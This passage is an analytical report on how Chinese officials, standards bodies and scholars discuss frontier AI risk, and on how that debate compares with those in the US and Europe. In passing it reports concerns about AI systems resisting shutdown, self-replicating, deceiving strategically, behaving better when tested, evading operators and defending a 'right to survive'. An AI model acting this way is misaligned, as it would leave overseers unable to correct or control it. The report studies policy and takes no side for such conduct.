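Phrases also travel from leaders to experts, which makes Xi's speech of July 2026 harder to interpret. He asked for close attention to AI's "inherent and derivative" risks (内生和衍生风险), categories that the standards committee TC260 had developed over the previous two years. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the committee's first framework had concentrated on inherent and application risks and the second had paid more attention to derivative ones. Xi's use of these terms is perhaps the best sign that specialists' vocabulary reached the top leadership, although speechwriters could have picked them up elsewhere.

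TC260's principle on preventing loss of control now repeats, word for word, a passage from Xi's speech calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. The same passage appears in the *Qiushi* essay and in an August article in *People's Daily*, Chen Zhimin's *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), which quotes Xi throughout and tells readers to study and implement his remarks. Because all three texts repeat Xi's statement, they do not count as separate expert warnings.

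### The Qiushi essay

The *Qiushi* essay of 16 November, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), goes further than Xi did. Its author signs as Qing Yuan (青原), with no affiliation, so nobody outside the journal can tell whether a scholar wrote it. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and the result might threaten human survival. Huang, Gao and their colleagues had made much the same argument in 2021.

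The warning takes up one sentence in a paragraph otherwise about deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan's remedies are also milder than the danger would suggest. The essay calls for red lines and for keeping AI under human control, but it recommends that countries start by cooperating on the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan reasons that rivals need to build trust before they can agree on anything harder. That may be realistic diplomacy, but progress on those subjects would not itself help anyone control an AI system that resists being switched off.

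On 27 November the journal's website republished the first part as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (*人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*). This version keeps the warning about survival but omits a later complaint about export controls, so the editors were evidently willing to give the warning more prominence. Sheehan includes party journals in the layer of his funnel that sets the limits of debate. The essay may therefore matter most as a signal to other writers that they can discuss the subject.

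### Zhou Bowen's working group

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9. A group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies had previously done most of this work. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and few posts give a Chinese scientist worried about frontier risk a more direct role in official rule-making. The vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute under the police ministry, a state centre that evaluates information technology security, and CAICT.

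At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year: risk grading for AI applications, assessment of companies' security capabilities, services that imitate human companionship, agents, guardrails and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could help keep AI under control, but the list includes no standard for the dangers that Zhou's laboratory tests for, such as strategic deception or self-replication.

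TC260 can work quickly once it has a framework to implement. Sheehan and Singer note that it published a draft plan of the necessary standards four months after the framework's first version, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

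Even without legal force, a framework can affect what companies do. Wen called the third version a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and suggested that companies that follow it will gain users' trust. Some of its concerns had already appeared in more specific guidelines. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under these guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines cover an agent that deletes the wrong files as well as one that evades its operator, which may be why they were easier to agree on than a rule about superintelligence.

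### Growth and rivalry with the United States

Framework 3.0 calls innovation and development the government's "first priority" (第一要务), in the same passage that promises to give development and safety equal weight and to study common rules for catastrophic risks. CAICT's January 2026 report begins with the State Council's plan to spread AI through the whole economy, and describes safety as a core that has to fit inside a "development flywheel". Sheehan and Singer conclude that Beijing weighs opportunities more heavily than risks in both rhetoric and practice.

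This favours some academic proposals over others. Tests, technical standards and limits on an agent's permissions can make customers more willing to buy AI, so they help growth, whereas a pause would not. Testing can also lag when a danger has no immediate commercial importance. CAICT's published results for 2025 covered only made-up answers and the security of coding models. It added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of that year covered only some of the new categories.

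Chinese definitions of AI safety now reflect rivalry with the United States. Framework 3.0's list of AI's inherent safety risks includes "individual countries" cutting off supplies of chips, software and services. Qing Yuan blames export controls and exclusive clubs of countries for destroying the trust needed for joint risk assessments. TC260 released the framework on 14 September, the same day that the foreign ministry rebuked Dario Amodei. A Chinese scholar could safely agree with TC260 about the danger that day but would have had to be careful about agreeing with Amodei.

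American policy also restricts the debate. According to AI Frontiers, BAAI's place on the US Entity List does not forbid non-commercial contact, but for a technical subject like AI, the limits are unclear enough to discourage such contact.

### Censorship, money and chips

In 2023 Sheehan found the debate on AI regulation unusually lively by Chinese standards. He thought this was because the subject was new and technical, and ministries had not yet built up interests to defend. But he found that few participants would go against the party's ideology, that no one would consider a policy that contradicted Xi's stated wishes, and that more subjects were becoming politically sensitive.

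Censorship has more clearly shaped priorities than suppressed warnings about loss of control, and the *Qiushi* essay suggests that the subject itself is permitted. According to Sheehan and Singer, control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they did not expect this to change. Regulators can refuse to approve a chatbot because of what it says about Taiwan, while most of the official text on loss of control is still advisory. Censorship also leaves gaps in the public record. If a scholar privately told officials that the party's own use of AI was a danger, the public would probably not hear of it.

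Known funding is scarce. CnAISDA has no budget of its own, and Concordia AI identified only a few small state grants for frontier safety in 2024. Some funding is available to scholars who can present extreme AI risk as a matter of national security. Weng Chunlu, the doctoral student who wrote about a "Chernobyl accident" in AI, acknowledges support from a major National Social Science Fund project on national security law. Such funding gives researchers a reason to use the state's vocabulary even when their interest is in the technology.

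Chinese safety researchers probably get little computing power, though the evidence is indirect because there are no public figures for their share. American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips, Chinese companies want those chips for their own models, and most of the leading safety groups are at universities, which have less money to buy them. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's testing for frontier risks lagged behind America's, which could result from a shortage of chips, a shortage of money or a later start.

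### Is the concern for show?

Sceptics have some evidence. Melanie Hart, an American China specialist, says in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing used its talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States, and often sent diplomats who lacked technical expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks China has little willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too. After the party's leadership called in 2024 for an "AI safety supervision system", many observers expected a national testing institute,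 but CnAISDA turned out to be mainly a body for talking to foreigners.

All of this evidence concerns the government and companies, and little of it bears on whether Yao or Zeng means what he says. Hart's complaint implies that the technical experts were often absent from the talks, so the talks hardly tested their sincerity.

The claim that this is a performance for foreigners also fits the frameworks poorly. TC260 publishes official English translations, and it presented the first version partly as a way to build agreement among governments. But it released the second during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and followed it with work on Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience was Chinese. Most foreigners have never heard of WG9, which would make it an odd choice for a performance aimed at them. In ChinaTalk's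 discussion of the 2026 summit, Sheehan described groups inside China raising these issues and then gaining some traction with the leadership.

Official concern has so far constrained Chinese developers very little, because adding a paragraph on loss of control to a voluntary framework does not delay any product. Companies show small signs of change. Concordia AI reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. Hart would judge the next round of diplomacy by whether China sends technical experts. A harder test, for domestic policy, would be whether TC260 writes a loss-of-control standard that a leading Chinese model fails, and whether regulators then keep that model off the market.

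## How the debate compares with those in the United States and Europe

Foreign doubts about China's sincerity usually rest on a comparison with the American debate, but few researchers have compared the two debates directly. Most of those who have done so leave out Europe. Its rules are easier to compare than its arguments.

### Which risks each side names

The most careful comparison is by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They read, in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents. They marked the passages that named a risk or a way of governing AI, then rated how closely the two countries agreed.

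| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Users' lack of information about a system; unreliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; labels on AI content |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; trial schemes |

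The "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities combines very different results. Both sides worried about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the Chinese somewhat less often. The Chinese documents contained little about persuasion and only a few signs of concern about self-replication or escape from human oversight. CAICT put hazardous chemicals under content security, with gambling and pornography, while President Biden, in his 2023 executive order, treated them as a weapons problem and considered how much more an AI system would help an attacker than the internet already does.

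These ratings depend heavily on the choice of documents. Siddiqui and colleagues collected them in April 2024, taking government texts from a policy database and from Concordia AI's first survey. They left out think-tank reports and international declarations, which excluded much of the academic debate. To a large extent, the study compares Chinese companies with the Biden administration. Companies supplied 48% of the Chinese passages but only 12% of the American ones. The executive branch supplied 85% of the American passages, many of them from Biden's order, which Donald Trump has since rescinded.

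Official lists of catastrophic risks have become more alike since then. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that TC260's safety framework, a California law of September 2025 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European code also includes harmful manipulation of people's behaviour. Concordia AI's monitoring platform now covers manipulation too, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about host Nathan Labenz's two-week visit in July 2026.

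Priorities still differ. Lee describes the American argument as safety against speed and the Chinese one as control against speed. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator want control over information and social order, while the planning agency and the industry ministry want rapid adoption. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. *Where are China's AI doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) lists risks to jobs, mental health and the Communist Party's grip on power among those the government has begun to address. Only the concern for the Party's power is distinctively Chinese. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, for example, a representative from Ohio asked which American workers and communities AI would hurt most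 (U.S. Congress, 2025).

Chinese confidence in the state may explain some of the difference. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. These measures would do little against a system running on computers abroad, and TC260 itself now warns of models that resist shutdown.

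### Shared methods and a shared report

Technical researchers in China and the West have more in common than their governments do. AI Frontiers reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute, to test models for frontier risks in 2025. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where speakers said they hoped it would match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI. They credited METR, Redwood Research and the British institute, among others, in their slides. Labenz also found pairs of similar Chinese and Western papers on self-replication, deception and models that behave better when they notice they are being tested.

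Some of these parallels come from imitation, because Chinese researchers know the Western debate much better than Westerners know the Chinese one. The Cognitive Revolution describes a large Chinese technology company that runs an AI agent to read American discussion of AI safety and report on it every day. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch. Imitation does not make the work insincere, and repeating an experiment is valuable in itself.

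Chinese and Western experts have also worked together on the International AI Safety Report 2026, a summary of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. Liu and Yuan, of a Fudan University research centre, introduced it to Chinese readers in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026) as the work of more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations. Such a large group can agree on the evidence without agreeing on how worried to be, and Western experts have no single level of concern that Chinese experts could share. The previous edition, quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), found that some experts considered loss of control within several years implausible and others considered it likely.

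### How soon they expect AGI

Prominent Chinese forecasts tend to put AGI later than those heard in Washington, though the evidence is thin. Huang Tiejun expects AGI in about 2045. In September 2025 Samuel Hammond, an economist at an American think tank, told a House committee that trends suggested the inventor Ray Kurzweil was "dead on" in predicting human-level AI by 2029, but some technologists disagree (Defense One, 2025).

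The 16-year gap exists partly because Huang and Kurzweil are predicting different things. Huang expects machines that would far outpace people, which is closer to superintelligence than to Kurzweil's human-level AI. Both predictions are also individual opinions. The 2021 survey by Zeng Yi and Sun Kang, in which 2050 was the most popular date, was broader but came before ChatGPT.

Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several American experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and laboratories did not take the prospect of AGI seriously. That view is now out of date for at least some companies, though jacquesthibs doubts that they expect superintelligence. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who has published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe,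 or read the scenario "AI 2027". The professor said no to both and called the scenario "too political". Since Chinese articles about "AI 2027" probably reached over a million readers, the professor's answer may reflect what academics are comfortable discussing more than what they know.

### Who speaks and who answers back

University professors and scientists at state-backed institutes lead the Chinese debate, while company executives, non-profits and elected politicians play a much larger part in the United States. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a collection of statements from both countries, includes Dario Amodei's Senate testimony, a proposal by four senators for managing extreme risks, and Representative Don Beyer's argument that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. According to Lawfare,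 courts, journalists and local communities also shape American policy, whereas the Chinese state suppresses dissent.

Labenz thinks the deepest structural difference is that China has no equivalent of America's AI safety non-profits. In America, a few unconventional people can persuade one rich patron to fund an unpopular idea for a decade, and he credits this arrangement with creating nearly all of the Western field. Concordia AI is a partial exception in China, but most comparable work there takes place in universities. This made the subject academically respectable early, but it also left the work to people with university careers to protect, who have little to gain from campaigning against a government policy or a major company.

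Americans also argue with each other on the record. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Dusty Johnson told Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that safety and speed were conflicting values. Clark replied that airbags and seat belts had made the car market bigger. Thomas Mahnken, another witness, sided with Johnson. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua had also used cars to argue that society can make a technology safer as it spreads, but he did so in a newspaper article, where nobody could question him about the comparison. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes several leading scientists' ideas as fuzzy and suggests that they have not faced rigorous debate.

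Some of the Chinese debate may take place in private. Companies talk to the internet regulator weekly and sometimes daily, according to The Cognitive Revolution, and they presumably object to some of what it tells them.

### What they ask of governments

Chinese officials want the United Nations at the centre of international AI rules. China's 2023 initiative on AI governance took this position and said that "no country should be left behind". In the American texts that Wasil and Durgin collected, by contrast, a Senate bill sought coalitions of "like-minded countries", and the American AI Safety Institute wanted to lead an international network of similar bodies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. AI Frontiers concludes that China cares more about spreading AI than about frontier safety, both at home and abroad.

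China's State Council wants the adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, Lee reports. American politicians care about growth too. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But Chinese officials treat unequal access to AI as a problem that safety governance should solve, while many in Washington see the spread of Chinese AI as a danger. Mahnken told Congress that China's technology promotes authoritarianism wherever it goes. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats China's diplomacy at the UN as a strategic offensive.

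The rules for developers are more comparable, as the provisions described by Zhang and colleagues show.

| Place | What developers prepare | Incidents | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | A safety framework with tiers of risk | Report within two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary code; one way to comply with a binding law |
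| California | A public framework for catastrophic risks | Report within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | A similar public framework | Report within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| China | Safety records and tests for 31 kinds of risk, mostly not catastrophic | Guidance with ten types of incident and four levels of severity | Registration is compulsory; the incident guidance is not |

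Chinese regulators mainly supervise the service a company offers to the public, while American safety researchers ask what anyone could do with the model itself. Labenz thinks the Chinese approach makes some sense, because few individuals can run a trillion-parameter model, so the company offering it is a practical place to intervene. He also thinks it makes officials too relaxed about open weights. They believe they could remove a dangerous model from the Chinese internet by pressuring cloud providers. No other government could do the same, and a biological attack planned with a copy abroad could still reach China.

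### Company safety policies in China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues, whose universities include Tsinghua, Fudan, Tongji and Oxford, want China to adopt frontier safety policies, a safeguard that American companies developed. In such a policy, a developer decides in advance which protections it will add if a model reaches a particular dangerous capability. For example, it might promise stronger security for a model's weights once the model can give substantial help with a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

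China already has a system for earthquakes, epidemics and major accidents into which these policies could fit. It has four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

Capability thresholds and planned safeguards would belong to the first phase, and regular tests to the second, where they would work rather like earthquake sensors. Regulators would require a safety policy and a set of catastrophic-risk tests before registering a model. Developers already submit records and pass tests before a launch, so this would extend existing checks. The policies contribute less to the last two phases, for which Zhang and colleagues suggest cutting off access to a dangerous model and investigating afterwards without assigning blame.

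Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the texts they compare, and the ones they discuss suit their proposal. Their main evidence that the Chinese authorities take catastrophe seriously is a national emergency plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the list also includes network data security, and it does not show how severe an AI incident the drafters had in mind. Zhang and colleagues concede that existing Chinese rules mostly address content and ordinary security. Their American evidence comes from two states, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The convergence they find between a Chinese standards committee and regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany is real, but it leaves out much of the argument in Washington.

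The proposal would also require Chinese companies to disclose more than they do now. The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had not published the promised safety frameworks by December 2025, but neither had five of the other 17 signatories. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Labenz's best guess is that both companies and officials regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping.

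National averages hide large differences between American companies. According to The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger safeguards than anyone else, and most of the gap between American and Chinese companies would disappear if these two were excluded. Anthropic sponsored the episode, but Labenz also cites tests by Concordia AI and the research group FAR.AI that rank the companies in the same order. He criticises Anthropic as well. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, which weakened the approach that Zhang and colleagues want China to copy.

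### Is there a parallel conversation?

Many Americans say the United States should slow down before it loses control of AI, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson often hears this reasoning from people who admit they know little about China. It gives each side of the American debate a reason to care what Chinese experts think and to prefer a particular answer.

When Johnson asked whether too much attention to safety could slow the United States down, Mahnken said "Absolutely" and worried that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots". He added, without offering evidence, that it was his "suspicion" that there was no parallel conversation in China "about all the risks". Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* introduced the remark with a firmer claim, that China "likely has no such fears".

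The suspicion was literally wrong, since the South China Morning Post had reported Andrew Yao's warning about existential risks the day before the hearing on 25 June 2025. It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that such worries do not slow Chinese developers down. Labenz points out that regulators kept Chinese chatbots off the market for about six months in 2023 while they wrote standards. But those standards were mainly about content, so the delay does not show that Beijing would hold companies back because of loss-of-control risks.

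The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Its July 2026 memo gives the impression that Chinese leaders and scientists share its fears. However, MIRI collected statements that showed a "desire to coordinate", which is not the same as sharing those fears. Premier Li's call for a global framework, for instance, expresses no particular fear, and Wong and Fedasiuk see the same kind of diplomacy as a threat. Seven of the memo's 12 entries are official statements or agreements, and Zeng Yi appears in four of the other five.

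Wasil and Durgin were more open about the limits of their method. They searched for Chinese terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", favoured officials and senior experts, and kept only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. This selection made it almost certain that they would find experts in both countries expressing concern. The collection is still a useful record of who has said what. In one entry, from 2020, Fang Binxing, best known for his work on China's internet censorship system, warned that machines defending a "right to survive" could bring disaster. Several of the Chinese quotations are about political content, a difference that MIRI's memo leaves out.

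Neither collection can show how common a view is, because neither counts the experts who disagree or say nothing. The two are also not independent, since both quote Zeng's comparison of people with ants, China's 2023 initiative and the Bletchley Declaration. A Chinese analyst could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion about the United States, that Americans are not discussing the risks, by quoting Vance's remark about hand-wringing, Mahnken's remark about knots and Trump's description of efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy".

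China Media Project offers a third view, that China and the West both talk about safe AI but mean fundamentally different things by it. This fits the official documents better than the other two readings do. It is less true of the technical researchers, who use the same tests as their Western counterparts and often cite the same papers.

Actions that require sacrifice would be better evidence of sincere concern about AI risk than more quotations. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers sincerely believe in climate change, because energy security alone would not explain why they are trying to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. The equivalent for AI would be a restriction that hurts Chinese developers and that neither censorship nor rivalry with the United States can explain. Chan dates the change in China's climate policy to the late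 2000s and thinks AI safety likewise needs to become a domestic priority for Chinese policymakers, instead of looking like a foreign demand.
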